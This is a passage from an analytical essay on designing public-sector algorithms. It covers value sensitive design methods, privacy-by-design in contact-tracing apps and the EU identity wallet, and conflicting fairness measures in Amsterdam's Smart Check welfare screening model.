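The same could happen with the right to contest a decision. One team might take contesting to mean correcting errors. It would build an online form for claimants to flag a wrong income figure, and its reviewers could reverse a decision only if a figure was wrong. Another team might take it to mean getting a hearing, and let claimants argue that a rule should not apply to them. If a woman's payments stopped because she had changed address three times in a year, and all the data were correct, the first team's reviewers could not reverse the decision. The second team's reviewers could hear that she was escaping a violent partner. The first design would probably correct simple mistakes much faster, though, and both could pass all four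 tests in the table.

Written guidance still leaves room for interpretation. Dainow and Brey's rule that a human must decide important personal matters also calls for ways to seek redress, but a team whose software only makes recommendations could conclude that the rule does not apply to it. The team would then turn to the requirement on complaints, which is only that developers should consider them "whenever relevant".

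When stakeholders disagree about a design, van de Poel suggests finding out whether the dispute is about a value's relevance, importance or definition, or about what the value requires in this case. For disputes over features, value sensitive design offers a technique called value dams and flows. The team should usually include features that nearly everyone wants (flows) and avoid features that some people strongly oppose (dams). In the housing office, a clear notice would be a flow, and a rule that payments stop during an appeal would almost certainly be a dam for claimants.

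People can also agree on a requirement without sharing a reason for it. The treasury may want a decision log for its auditors, and a claimants' group may want the same log for appeals. Van de Poel is warier of negotiated compromises, because powerful stakeholders can win acceptance for a design that remains morally unacceptable to people who took no part in the negotiations.

Somebody in government has to settle these disputes before launch, and the choice can last for years. In *The Need for Deployment Norms in Value Sensitive Data-Sharing Infrastructures*, Van de Wal, Dirksen and colleagues (2026) argue that value sensitive design helps officials see that values conflict but gives them no standard for deciding which value prevails, or whether to add safeguards, keep a human in the process or cancel the system. Agreement among stakeholders does not supply that standard, because it does not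 explain why one value should give way to another. Van de Wal and colleagues conclude that officials need a further normative framework for such decisions. Their argument is about data-sharing systems between agencies, but it applies just as well to a benefits office choosing between the two kinds of appeal.

### Rules or judgement

Beard and Longstaff decline to write detailed rules because they fear a culture of compliance. Dainow and Brey instead give developers predefined tasks. They argue that engineers generally lack the skills to recognise and analyse ethical problems, and that such tasks are more effective than asking them for philosophical deliberation. Developers already use this kind of method for reliability and security. They are also more likely to do ethical work when a deadline is close if it is part of their normal routine.

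The two sides differ less than they seem to. Dainow and Brey's tasks specify what to do but seldom how, and many include a qualifier such as "whenever possible". A developer who has to "consider how decisions made by the system will be explainable" still has to do nearly all of the thinking. Beard and Longstaff want designers to demonstrate how they met each principle, and any large organisation would soon write checklists for doing so.

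Dainow and Brey answer the objection that predefined tasks leave no room for reflection by separating routine issues from special ones. Routine issues, such as handling personal data or checking for bias, come up in nearly every project and need little debate. Special issues are specific to one project, and an ethicist should look for them with the developers in an early impact assessment. This division is reasonable, but it puts bias in the wrong category. Although running a bias check may be routine, deciding whether single parents should face the same fraud threshold as everyone else is a moral choice, and a team that treats it as routine may not notice that it has made one.

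They also respond to the complaint that the method is too cumbersome, with some 30 pages to read and dozens of actions to carry out. They argue that a project can take several person-years, and that even half a percent of this time could amount to weeks or months. This is optimistic, because on a project of five person-years, with 220 working days in each, half a percent is five and a half days, or about 40 minutes for each of the 63 tasks. Some tasks, such as a formal assessment of bias in the data, would take far longer. The method may well be worth the time, but a public body should plan to spend much more than half a percent of the project on it.

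Another approach, known as embedded ethics, is to put an ethicist in the development team. The ethicist can notice a moral choice when it arises and discuss it with the person making it, which no list can do. Dainow and Brey welcome ethicists but doubt that they are enough. They argue that most ethicists know too little about building AI to recommend particular actions, and that a team relying on one has no other guidance when that person leaves. A small council is also unlikely to employ an ethicist.

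Catapang (2026), in *Building the Ethical AI Framework of the Future*, relies on rules more than anyone else cited here. He proposes three gates at every stage of an AI system's development and use: one for measured performance and safety, one for legal and procedural compliance, and one for carbon and water budgets. If a system misses a threshold, the gate can automatically block its release or return it to an earlier version. This would prevent a manager from overriding a failed test. But someone still has to set the thresholds, and enforcing a four-week limit on appeals doesn't help them decide whether four weeks is fair.

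Rules are probably best used to protect decisions that people have already argued about. The housing office needs judgement to decide whether an appeal is a correction or a hearing. Once it has decided, it needs a rule, because otherwise each new developer will reopen the question.

### What studies of the methods have found

Researchers have published many papers about these methods but rarely tested them. Winkler and Spiekermann searched for work on value sensitive design from 1996 to 2016 and were able to read 219 papers. Of these, 106 came from related fields and applied none of the three investigations. Another 63 only analysed the meaning of values, 22 contributed individual techniques, and 11 proposed extensions. In the remaining 17, about 8% of the total, researchers had developed a technology using all three investigations.

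Even these 17 projects often skipped parts of the method. Only four reported going back and forth between the investigations, which Winkler and Spiekermann consider central to the approach. Three described a specific or reproducible way of identifying stakeholders. All 17 came up with technical measures to support their values, but 11 mostly matched the values to known features of existing technology, relying largely on the researchers' background knowledge. Seven recognised that values might conflict, and only one of those had a structured way to handle conflicts, the "value dams and flows" method. The projects ranged from managing cookies in a web browser to helping deaf-blind people use public transport, and none was a system for deciding who gets a public benefit.

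Those figures end in 2016 and depend on what authors chose to report, so some teams may have iterated without mentioning it. Later reviewers have reached broadly similar conclusions. According to van de Wal and colleagues, a 2023 review by Gerdes and Frandsen covering almost three decades of research found that practice in the technical investigations still varied widely and needed more development. Van de Poel wrote in 2024 that there seemed to be few good examples of teams addressing several values throughout a design and systematically evaluating it afterwards.

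There is better evidence on the first step, finding the values. In *Eliciting Values for Technology Design with Moral Philosophy* (2022), Bednar and Spiekermann gave 71 master's students in information systems a short introduction to three ethical theories. Each student then analysed a bike courier app, a smart teddy bear or a telemedicine platform. The students considered the consequences of the product's widespread use (utilitarianism), how it might change people's characters (virtue ethics), and which of their own universal rules it might support or harm (deontology, the ethics of duty).

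The students produced 1,471 ideas, of which 1,264 concerned values or virtues. The coders grouped these under 113 headings. Utilitarianism yielded the most ideas (583), followed by virtue ethics (386) and deontology (295). The theories also led students to different kinds of ideas. Nearly all of the virtues came up under virtue ethics, including courage, which a constant digital companion might weaken in a child. Deontology produced the largest share of values that are good in themselves, such as equality. The totals give only a rough comparison of the theories, because the students did the deontological analysis last and may have been tired or short of new ideas. All the students used all three theories, so the study cannot show how many ideas they would have had without them.

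These results suggest that technical people can deliberate about ethics, since the students had only introductory lessons. They also support the use of lists of values. Using three theories, 71 people identified only one environmental value, the greener city that might result if couriers rode bicycles instead of driving, and nobody raised transparency for the teddy bear. A team that began with Dainow and Brey's six values would have been unlikely to miss either. A public body could let people find values for themselves first, to avoid steering them towards the obvious answers, and then use a published list to look for gaps. This would take little work.

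Evidence from public projects remains thin. In *Developing Public Values Based AI Systems Using Value Sensitive Design*, Slingerland, Ongena and van Steenbergen mainly present a plan to study how public bodies can build public values into AI systems and then confirm that they are present. Van de Wal and colleagues reviewed literature and did not follow a working system. Catapang set the criteria for judging his gates in advance, which is good practice, but left the trial for later.

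Checking whether a design embeds the values its makers intended may be the hardest part, and Van de Poel holds that there are currently no good methods for doing so. The tests in the benefits example could show that notices are clear, logs are complete and reviewers are able to act. To learn whether wrongly refused claimants get their money back, the office would have to follow real cases after launch, including those of people who never appealed.

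## Building privacy limits into the architecture

Privacy is easier to check in a design than most values, because outsiders can often find out what data a system collects, where the data go and who can read them. If a housing office never asks about nationality, nobody can later search its files for foreigners. This is a technical safeguard, a limit built into the system. If the office asks but promises not to use the answers against anyone, claimants have only a policy safeguard, which rests on a promise, a rule or a law.

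### Cavoukian's principles and Article 25

Ann Cavoukian, a former privacy commissioner of the Canadian province of Ontario, developed the idea of privacy by design in the 1990s. According to Cavoukian's *Privacy By Design*, an international conference of privacy regulators unanimously recognised it in October 2010 as an essential part of privacy protection. Her seven principles are, in paraphrase:

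1. Prevent privacy harms instead of repairing them afterwards.
2. Make privacy the default, so that people get it without doing anything.
3. Embed privacy in the design and don't add it on at the end.
4. Keep full functionality, so that privacy does not come at the expense of other goals.
5. Protect data from collection to deletion.
6. Keep practices visible, so that others can check them.
7. Put the interests of the user first.

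The fourth is the most doubtful, since privacy and accessibility can conflict even in a careful design. It works better as advice to keep looking for a design that serves both.

Article 25 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), *Data protection by design and by default*, made a version of the idea a legal duty in the European Union when the regulation took effect in May 2018. Controllers, the organisations that decide why and how to use personal data, must take "appropriate technical and organisational measures" to put data protection principles into effect, both when they choose a system and while they run it. They may take account of cost, risk and the state of the art. By default, they may process only the data they need for each specific purpose. This limit applies to how much data they collect, what they do with it, how long they keep it and who can see it.

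Before the regulation took effect, Bygrave predicted in *Data Protection by Design and by Default* that flaws in the article would limit its influence on how people develop information systems. One of his complaints was that it gives too little incentive to build privacy into the technology itself. The wording supports this complaint, because an "organisational" measure can be a staff rule about who may open a file, so a controller can meet much of the duty with policy safeguards. The article also places no direct duty on a vendor that only writes the software.

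### How DP-3T traces contacts without a central list

In spring 2020, governments wanted phones to warn people who had been near someone with COVID-19. Human tracers rely on an infected person's memory, and nobody can name the stranger who sat behind them on a bus. A European consortium, PEPP-PT, began working on this but split over where to keep the data. According to *Demystifying COVID-19 digital contact tracing* (2020), several members left to develop a decentralised alternative, DP-3T. Troncoso, Payer and colleagues describe three versions in *Decentralized Privacy-Preserving Proximity Tracing* (2020). The simplest works as follows when a woman shares a bus with a stranger on Thursday and tests positive on Saturday.

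1. Her phone holds a secret key for each day. It makes each new key from the last one with a hash function, H, so that SK<sub>t</sub> = H(SK<sub>t−1</sub>). A hash is easy to compute forwards and practically impossible to reverse. Anyone who learns Wednesday's key can work out Thursday's, but not Tuesday's.
2. From the day's key, the phone derives a set of short-lived identifiers. If each one lasts 15 minutes, it needs 24 × 60 / 15 = 96 a day. It broadcasts them over Bluetooth in random order, and a listener who hears two of them can't tell that they came from the same phone.
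3. The stranger's phone stores the identifiers it hears, together with the date and the strength of the signal, which gives a rough idea of distance. It deletes them after 14 days.
4. When the woman tests positive, the health authority authorises an upload. If she chooses to go ahead, her phone sends a server the key for the first day on which she was probably contagious, say Wednesday. It then picks a new random key, so that nobody can follow her afterwards.
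5. Every phone downloads Wednesday's key, recomputes her identifiers from that day on and compares them with those it has stored. The stranger's phone finds a match from Thursday and, if the contact was close and long enough, warns him.

The server only passes keys along, so it never receives any information that the stranger was on the bus. The health authority finds out only if he contacts it.

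In a central design, the server creates the identifiers and knows which user each one belongs to. After a positive test, the woman's phone uploads the identifiers it has *heard*, rather than the key to those it has *sent*, as in DP-3T. The server can then look up the stranger and notify him. *SpreadMeNot* (2020), which compares several protocols, points out that in PEPP-PT's central version anyone with the server's encryption keys could track every registered citizen. The table is based on Troncoso and colleagues' comparison of DP-3T with PEPP-PT's system and the one behind Singapore's TraceTogether app.

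| What an authority could learn | Central design | Simplest DP-3T design |
|---|---|---|
| Who was near a diagnosed user | Yes, with times | No |
| Who is at risk | Yes | Only if that person gets in touch |
| Who mixes with whom | A growing part of the network, as more diagnosed users upload | No |
| Where a user has been | Possible for any user, if receivers have recorded the identifiers in different places | Possible only for diagnosed users during the contagious period, with the same receivers |

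The last row shows the main weakness of DP-3T. Once the woman's key is public, anybody who set up Bluetooth receivers around town can pick out her identifiers and reconstruct part of her week. *Privacy-Preserving Contact Tracing* (2020) concludes that the protocol leaks too much about infected people, and cites an analysis by the cryptographer Serge Vaudenay, who argued that decentralisation opens new attacks on privacy. Troncoso and colleagues partly answer this with a second version, in which a diagnosed user's identifiers have no common key and she can leave out any periods she wants to keep private, though phones must download more data. Decentralisation therefore shifts some of the risk from surveillance of everyone by the state to surveillance of infected people by technically skilled snoopers. This seems a good trade for a system that a government may be tempted to reuse.

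### What happened to the promise in Singapore

Singapore decided against Apple and Google's phone-based contact-tracing system, which closely resembled DP-3T. In *Minister for Foreign Affairs Dr Vivian Balakrishnan's Skype Interview* (2020), a transcript from Singapore's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, Balakrishnan, who also ran the country's digital programme, explains that he wanted human tracers to know how, when, where and from whom people had caught the virus.

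TraceTogether had technical safeguards. It recorded Bluetooth contacts but no locations, kept the records encrypted on the user's phone or on a small token, and deleted them after 25 days. The government published the source code. But it also held the registration details that connected the records to people, and could decrypt the data a person's device had exchanged with others. Balakrishnan (2021), in *TraceTogether Programme Data Deregistration*, explained that nobody could decrypt that data once officials deleted the person's registration from the server.

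The rest of the protection depended on a promise. In June 2020, the South China Morning Post's *Singapore to give out coronavirus tracing devices called TraceTogether Tokens* quoted Balakrishnan's assurance that the data were "only used for contact tracing". On 4 January 2021, Tan told Parliament that the police could obtain the data for criminal investigations (*Oral Reply to Parliamentary Question on Whether TraceTogether Data will be Used*, 2021). The next day, Balakrishnan admitted that he had not thought of the Criminal Procedure Code when he gave his assurance (*Clarification on the Usage of TraceTogether Data*, 2021). By then, 78% of residents were taking part. The Star's *Singapore used contact tracing data in case involving murder* (2021) reported that the police had already used the data in a murder case.

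Singapore's police could obtain contact tracing data without breaking into any system, because they could order a person to hand over a phone or token and the government already had the means to read it. Public support fell after this became public, according to Fortune (2021). In *Upcoming Legislative Provisions For Usage Of Data From Digital Contact Tracing Solutions* (2021), from Singapore's Ministry of Digital Development and Information, the government acknowledged its error and announced a law limiting police use of the data to seven categories of serious offence. Parliament passed the law in February 2021.

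DP-3T would have given the police much less. A seized phone contains a list of random numbers, and no server can turn them into names. But each phone also keeps its own recent keys, so police who held both a victim's and a suspect's phone could in principle work out whether the two had met in the past two weeks.

### Britain's two apps and what the second achieved

Britain's health service also began with a centralised app, which it tested on the Isle of Wight in spring 2020. The government abandoned it that June, largely because iPhones restricted the app's use of Bluetooth when it ran in the background. Singapore had the same problem. *Factsheet* (2020), from Singapore's Ministry of Digital Development and Information, describes TraceTogether as unreliable on iPhones because of a feature of Apple's operating system that no app design could reliably overcome.

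The successor, the NHS COVID-19 app, used Apple and Google's decentralised system and launched in England and Wales on 24 September 2020. In *Epidemiological impacts of the NHS COVID-19 app in England and Wales*, Kendall, Tsallis and colleagues (2023) estimate that in its first year the app's contact tracing averted about 1 million cases (450,000 to 1.4 million in their sensitivity analysis), 44,000 hospital cases (20,000 to 60,000) and 9,600 deaths (4,600 to 13,000).

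Nobody can count infections that did not happen, so Kendall and colleagues estimated them by multiplying five quantities for each day: the number of notifications, the share of notified people who were infected, the fraction of their infectious period between the notification and when they would otherwise have found out, the reduction in their risky contacts during that time, and the number of later cases each would have led to. Suppose the app notifies 1,000 people and 6% of them, or 60, are infected. If half of their infectious period falls in that window and they cut their risky contacts by 60%, the app prevents the equivalent of 18 people's full infectious periods (60 × 0.5 × 0.6). If each would have led to five further cases, the app averts 90. The half and the five are invented for this example, but the 6% and the 60% are close to the figures Kendall and colleagues used for late 2020.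 Their central estimate for the whole year is about one case averted for every seven notifications.

The weakest number is the reduction in risky contacts, because the app did not record whether anyone stayed at home. Kendall and colleagues assumed 60% until mid-May 2021, with a plausible range of 38% to 82%, and 40% after that. They also assumed that everything else, including lockdowns, would have been the same without the app. Some of them worked for the UK Health Security Agency, which was responsible for the app. But several of their choices probably make the estimate too low, such as leaving out the effect of people seeing fewer friends to avoid a notification.

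Other evidence supports a real effect. The odds of reporting a positive test were usually more than three times as high for recently notified users as for other users, so the app was finding people at higher risk. Kendall and colleagues also cite an earlier study of the first three months, which estimated a 13% reduction in cases with a model of this kind and a 24% reduction with a statistical comparison of different areas. People in areas with high uptake may have been more careful anyway, which could explain part of the 24% figure. But on 29 October 2020 a new version of the app began sending 2.9 times as many notifications per case, and the estimated effect rose by a factor of 2.4 to 2.8. General caution is unlikely to have risen so sharply in the same week.

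The app therefore very probably made people better off while giving the state very little information about them. This does not show that the decentralised design worked better than a central one would have. An evaluation of the Isle of Wight trial found that the local epidemic improved markedly, but could not separate the first app's effect from the effects of the other measures.

Stronger privacy did not always bring higher take-up. Singapore reached 78%, far above the 29% of eligible people who had the British app in December 2020, although Troncoso and colleagues had expected that only apps with privacy built in would be widely accepted. However, Singapore had given out free tokens, and its residents joined while they still had the minister's assurance about privacy.

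### What the limits cost, and who set them

Health agencies gave up information they had good reason to want. The British app could not show tracers who had infected whom or where. Researchers could not tell how many of the contacts the app notified had also heard from a human tracer, or whether one user had entered positive tests on several days. Kendall and colleagues say that the anonymous, aggregated and minimal data limited their analysis. The uncertainty about how many lives the app saved is partly a result of its privacy protections.

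Troncoso and colleagues deliberately accepted this drawback. They ruled out epidemiological research as a goal, partly because they thought it unwise to combine an untested technology with a new research programme. They also doubted that the data would reveal chains of infection, since proximity between two phones does not prove that one owner infected the other. This only partly answers Singapore's argument, because a human tracer who knows the names and the day of contact can ask further questions.

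Apple and Google also gained influence over public health policy. They and the UK's privacy regulator approved the design of the British app, including the data it collected. *A Survey of COVID-19 Contact Tracing Apps* (2020) describes Switzerland's pilot app of May 2020 as the first official release to use the companies' system, so even the country where much of DP-3T originated depended on them. Apple and Google's system used one key per day, while Troncoso and colleagues recommended a new one every two or four hours, because a shorter period reveals less about a diagnosed person's movements. The companies stopped governments from collecting more data, which many people welcomed. But they could just as easily have set looser terms, and voters cannot remove them as they can a health minister.

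### The EU digital identity wallet

The European Union is trying to build similar limits into a permanent system. Its digital identity wallet is a phone app for storing official documents such as an identity card, a driving licence or a disability certificate. Member states must offer one, but citizens don't have to use it.

The first limit is selective disclosure, which lets a person prove one fact without showing the whole document. Suppose a shop has to check that a customer is over 18. Beforehand, the government combines each fact about her with a different random number, runs each combination through a hash function, and signs the list of results. At the till, her phone reveals only "over 18" and the random number that goes with it. The shop hashes the two together, finds the result on the signed list and checks the signature, without learning her name or address.

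The second limit, unlinkability, means that nobody can tell that two uses of the wallet involve the same person. It is harder to achieve because the signed list looks the same every time. If the customer later proves a different fact at a clinic, the shop and the clinic can compare signatures and discover that they served the same woman. The government can also recognise the list it signed.

In 2024 a group of cryptographers criticised the wallet's technical framework for relying on ordinary signatures of this kind. They recommended anonymous credentials, which let a phone prove that it holds a valid signature without showing it, using a new mathematical proof each time. However, the security chips in most phones don't support the necessary mathematics. A simpler remedy is to issue credentials in batches and use each one only once, which stops the shop and the clinic from matching their records.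 But if a government keeps a record of which credentials it issued to whom, it can still identify the shop's customer if the shop passes on what it saw, and only the law protects citizens against that. Euronews' *One wallet, 27 systems* (2026) reports warnings from digital rights groups that the safeguards are not ready and that the wallet could make Europeans easier to track.

Few EU countries have finished building their digital identity wallets, which are due by 24 December 2026. Early in the year, the EU's cybersecurity agency found that no wallet had been deployed or certified, and it expected no technical standard for wallet security by the end of the year, according to Biometric Update's *EU Commission doubtful all member states will be able launch EUDI wallets* (2026). By mid-September, Euronews' *EU digital wallet* (2026) counted three member states that had delivered and 24 that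 would miss the deadline. *Where each country in Europe stands on EUDI Wallet adoption*, a tracker run by a company that sells wallet technology, also showed three in production on 26 October. It listed Denmark's app as live, although it lacked some of the wallet's functions, and gave 2 January 2027 as Germany's launch date. In December, a Latvian official said practically no country would be ready in time, as Daily Baltic's *EU digital identity wallet likely to launch in first half of 2027* (2026) reported. He may have been applying a stricter test than these counts did, since the European Commission was still working on the certification requirements.

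A late launch leaves time to improve the design. It also pressures governments to release whatever works and add unlinkability later, when millions of people will already hold the older credentials.

### When a technical safeguard lasts

A useful way to test a safeguard is to ask what a future minister would have to do to get round it. In Singapore, the police used an existing power to obtain contact-tracing data that the state could already read. A British minister who wanted the same records from the NHS contact-tracing app would have needed Apple and Google's agreement and a new version of the app on millions of phones, and still could not have learned about past meetings. A technical safeguard outlasts a policy one when the data were never collected, or when nobody within the government's reach holds the key to them.

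Architectural limits are much weaker against changes to what a system will collect in future. Whoever controls the updates can remove the limit, so publishing the code helps only if outsiders keep checking that the version on people's phones matches it. Encryption doesn't protect people from the organisation that holds the key, as TraceTogether's users found out. Some limits can't be technical. Software can't keep the wallet optional if landlords start refusing tenants who don't have one, and selective disclosure is little help if a shop insists on seeing the full identity card.

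Policy safeguards can last too. Singapore's 2021 law required the government to delete the contact data once it no longer needed the system. In *Discontinuation of TraceTogether and SafeEntry* (2024), Singapore's Ministry of Digital Development and Information announced that the government had done so by 1 February 2024, except for the data from one murder case, which the police will keep indefinitely. The law worked better than the minister's promise, probably because it listed the permitted uses and made a particular official responsible for deleting the data. A later parliament could still have amended the law while the data existed.

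Most public systems will need both limits built into the design and rules that people enforce. A housing office cannot avoid identifying people to the extent that DP-3T does, because it has to know whom it is paying. But it can leave out questions it doesn't need, delete bank statements automatically once it has checked them, and give its fraud team a separate database without medical notes. It still depends on rules about who may look at the records it has to keep under claimants' names, and on someone with the authority to enforce those rules.

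## Turning fairness into a measured property: Amsterdam's welfare algorithm

Fairness is harder for outsiders to check than a privacy limit, because someone has to run the system on real cases and count its mistakes for each group. Amsterdam did this at length between 2019 and 2023 while developing Smart Check, an algorithm for screening welfare applications. The city also gave journalists its code and ran their tests on its data, which public bodies rarely do.

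### What the city set out to build

When someone in Amsterdam applies for welfare, a caseworker checks the application for irregularities and passes suspicious applications to investigators. The investigators can ask for bank statements, summon the applicant and sometimes visit the home unannounced, which may delay payments. They find nothing wrong in more than half of these cases, according to figures from Harry Bodaar, a policy adviser to the city, in the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025).

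The city designed Smart Check to take over the caseworker's first screening. Officials wanted to investigate fewer people, find errors in a larger share of their investigations, and avoid bias against vulnerable groups. They knew the risks, since the national government had wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of childcare benefits fraud. According to a forecast in one internal document, the model would save €2.4 million a year and spare up to 125 residents from debt collection. Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025) describes preventing debt as the main aim, because people have to repay any benefits they should not have received.

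The developers chose an explainable boosting machine, a model that adds up the separate contribution of each piece of information, so that staff can see what raised or lowered a score. It used 15 features, including earlier benefits, assets and the number of addresses on file. They left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid stand-ins for them such as postcodes. The model flagged for investigation any application that scored above 0.56. According to *Researchworthiness*, the system's entry in the Algorithm Register, a public list of Dutch government algorithms, one employee then checked the flag, another investigated and a third made the decision. This process meets Dainow and Brey's requirement that a human make the final decision, but it doesn't protect an honest applicant from being investigated.

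The model learned from about 3,400 past investigations. Caseworkers had chosen whom to investigate, and the city admitted that their labels for the results were open to subjective interpretation. Sennay Ghebreab, whose research lab the city consulted, warned that a model trained on such records can learn old biases. The records were also quite unlike ordinary applications, since more than half carried the label "investigation-worthy", whereas caseworkers normally flagged about 7% of the beneficiary population.

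### Four measures of the same mistakes

A model's decision about whether to flag someone has four possible outcomes. True positives (TP) are people it flags correctly, and false positives (FP) are people it flags wrongly. True negatives (TN) are people it correctly leaves unflagged, and false negatives (FN) are people it should have flagged but didn't. Each measure below is calculated from these four counts and is "fair" when the result is the same for every group. The percentages are for the city's first model and come from Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*.

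| Measure | What it compares | Formula | Non-Dutch | Dutch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical parity | Flagged people as a share of the group | (TP + FP) / everyone | 53.04% | 34.58% |
| False positive share | Wrongly flagged people as a share of the group | FP / everyone | 17.68% | 13.70% |
| False positive rate | Wrongly flagged people as a share of those who should not have been flagged | FP / (FP + TN) | 43.88% | 25.86% |
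| False discovery rate | Wrongly flagged people as a share of those flagged | FP / (FP + TP) | 33.33% | 39.60% |

The model was biased against people without Dutch nationality by the first three measures and against Dutch people by the last, since flags on Dutch applicants were more likely to be mistakes. All the measures describe the same flags on the same people, so a city that published only one row could report bias against either group.

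### Why the measures conflict

The explanation lies in the base rates, the share of each group whose applications did warrant investigation. Lighthouse Reports' page does not list them, but they follow from the table. Among non-Dutch applicants, the wrongly flagged were 17.68% of the whole group and 43.88% of those who should not have been flagged. So the people who should not have been flagged made up 17.68 / 43.88, or 40.3%, of the group, which leaves a base rate of 59.7%. For Dutch applicants, 13.70 / 25.86 is 53.0%, and the base rate is 47.0%. For 10,000 people in each group, the model's results would be:

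| Result | Non-Dutch | Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Rightly flagged | 3,536 | 2,088 |
| Wrongly flagged | 1,768 | 1,370 |
| Missed | 2,435 | 2,614 |
| Rightly left alone | 2,261 | 3,928 |

These base rates are so high that they probably come from past investigations rather than from ordinary applicants. They are also recorded rates, so if caseworkers labelled non-Dutch people's applications more harshly, part of the gap between 59.7% and 47.0% comes from that harsher labelling.

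The false positive share equals the false positive rate multiplied by the share of the group that should not have been flagged. If the city adjusted the model until 15% of each group was wrongly flagged, an honest non-Dutch applicant would have a 37% chance of a wrongful flag (15 / 40.3) and an honest Dutch applicant a 28% chance (15 / 53.0). If base rates differ, both measures can be equal across groups only if the model flags nobody wrongly.

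A wider conflict involves the true positive rate, which is the share of people who should be flagged that the model does flag. Write *p* for the base rate, and FPR, TPR and FDR for the three rates. Then:

FDR / (1 − FDR) = (FPR / TPR) × (1 − *p*) / *p*

If two groups have the same FPR and TPR but different base rates, the right-hand side differs between them, and so must the FDR. No model can equalise all three unless it flags nobody wrongly or nobody rightly. Statistical parity, which requires flagging the same share of each group, also conflicts with equalising FPR and TPR. The share of a group that is flagged is TPR × *p* + FPR × (1 − *p*). When base rates differ, a model with the same FPR and TPR for both groups can flag equal shares only if its FPR equals its TPR, which makes its flags no better than random selection.

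A similar result holds for risk scores before anyone applies a threshold. Suppose that in every group, each score matches the actual chance that a person warrants investigation, so a score of 0.6 means a 60% chance. Suppose also that the average score among people who warrant investigation is the same in every group, and so is the average among those who don't. These conditions can all hold only if the base rates are equal or the scores predict perfectly.

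Lighthouse Reports overstates the mathematical results when it writes that reducing bias by one definition always increases it by another. The results rule out complete equality, but they leave room for improvement. If the city had randomly discarded 38% of its flags on non-Dutch applicants, their false positive rate would have fallen to about 27% and their flagged share to about 33%, both close to the Dutch figures, while their false discovery rate would have stayed at 33%. This would have been a poor policy, because the city would have missed more errors and treated people differently by nationality. But the example shows that a city has to measure the effects of each change, because the mathematical results don't determine whether it will cause a trade-off or how large that trade-off will be.

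### Why the city chose the false positive share

The City of Amsterdam's *The Fairness Handbook* (2022) contains a decision tree for choosing a fairness measure, adapted from a University of Chicago toolkit. A team first decides whether it cares about who gets selected or who suffers from errors. It then considers whether it trusts the labels in its data and whether the system's interventions help or hurt people. For a harmful intervention such as a fraud investigation, the tree leads to measures based on false positives. The team then chooses whether to measure these among everyone in the group (false positive share), people who are flagged (false discovery rate) or people who should not be flagged (false positive rate).

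Amsterdam chose the false positive share because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. It rejected the false discovery rate as too narrowly focused on the efficiency of the model's predictions. According to the handbook, the false positive share is also easier to calculate, because an office needs only the number of people it wrongly flagged and the size of the group. For the false positive rate, the office must also know how many of the people it left alone were honest, which it can find out only by investigating some of them.

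This choice was reasonable but open to doubt, because the city's own tree is meant to take a different branch when a team does not trust its labels. The team should then consider alternatives such as counterfactual fairness, which tests whether a decision would change if, say, the applicant's age did. The city had already admitted that its labels were partly subjective, and every false positive in its bias tests depended on somebody's judgement that an application had not been worth investigating.

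An honest applicant might also prefer the false positive rate, which measures an honest person's risk of being wrongly flagged. But in ordinary use, choosing it over the false positive share makes little difference. If base rates were 7% in one group and 5% in another, an equal false positive share of 15% would mean false positive rates of 16.1% and 15.8%. Either measure would still conflict with the false discovery rate.

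### Correcting the model by reweighting

The city tested the first model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Investigators re-examined the flagged applications, with no consequences for the applicants. People without Dutch nationality were about 30% more likely than Dutch people to be wrongly flagged, and people with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely as those with a Western one. Men were 14% more likely than women to be wrongly flagged. Leaving nationality out of the features had not prevented this, as one would expect from the handbook, because other features can carry the same information.

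The city also measured bias in its caseworkers' decisions, which few public bodies do before replacing staff with an algorithm. The caseworkers had the opposite bias and were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals.

To correct the model, the developers changed how much each past case counted in training. They gave more weight to investigation-worthy applications from people with Western nationalities and less to those from people with non-Western ones. For applications that had not warranted investigation, they did the reverse. Suppose the training data contain 100 people from each group, and 60 of the non-Western and 40 of the Western applications are investigation-worthy. If each of the 60 counts as 50/60 of a case and each of the 40 as 50/40, both groups appear to have 50 investigation-worthy applications. After a similar adjustment to the rest, the model has less reason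 to treat features that go with nationality as signs of error. (The numbers are invented, and the city's weights may have followed another formula.)

Reweighting does not set the false positive share directly, so the developers had to check its effect on their test data. The shares for Western and non-Western nationalities became almost equal, and internal tests showed a 20% improvement in accuracy over caseworkers. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, took these results as permission to continue.

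After reweighting, other gaps widened. The difference in false discovery rates between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants grew substantially. Full-time parents had already been more likely than other people to be wrongly flagged, and that difference also grew. The city did not notice because its bias analysis did not include whether applicants had children. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, wrote to officials that a model could treat migrants fairly on average and still discriminate against migrant women, or migrant women in certain postcodes, and that such biases would be hard to detect.

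### What happened with real applicants

The live pilot ran between April and August 2023, though accounts differ on the exact months. The model scored nearly 1,600 applications, and this time a flag could lead to a real investigation. According to Lighthouse Reports, women were 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants were more likely to be wrongly flagged than non-Dutch ones. This was roughly the reverse of the first model's bias. The model also flagged more people for investigation than caseworkers had, and it was hardly any better at finding applications that warranted investigation.

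Lighthouse Reports attributes the extra investigations to a threshold that was too low for ordinary applicants, and the arithmetic supports this. In the data behind the first table, the model flagged about 44% of the Dutch applicants it should have flagged and 26% of those it should not have. If those rates applied to 1,000 people of whom 70 warranted investigation, the model would flag about 31 people correctly and 240 wrongly. Nearly nine in ten flags would be mistakes, compared with four in ten in the original data. The city could have raised the threshold, but nobody has a comparable explanation for why the bias reversed.

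Part of the reversal may have been chance. If half of the 1,600 applicants were women, and the model wrongly flagged 132 women and 108 men, it would have wrongly flagged women 22% more often. A fair model would produce a gap at least that large in about one pilot in eleven. The same percentage difference across more wrongful flags would be stronger evidence of bias. In its own account of the project, the City of Amsterdam calls the bias analysis inconclusive, and de Koning said only that the city could not definitely rule out discrimination.

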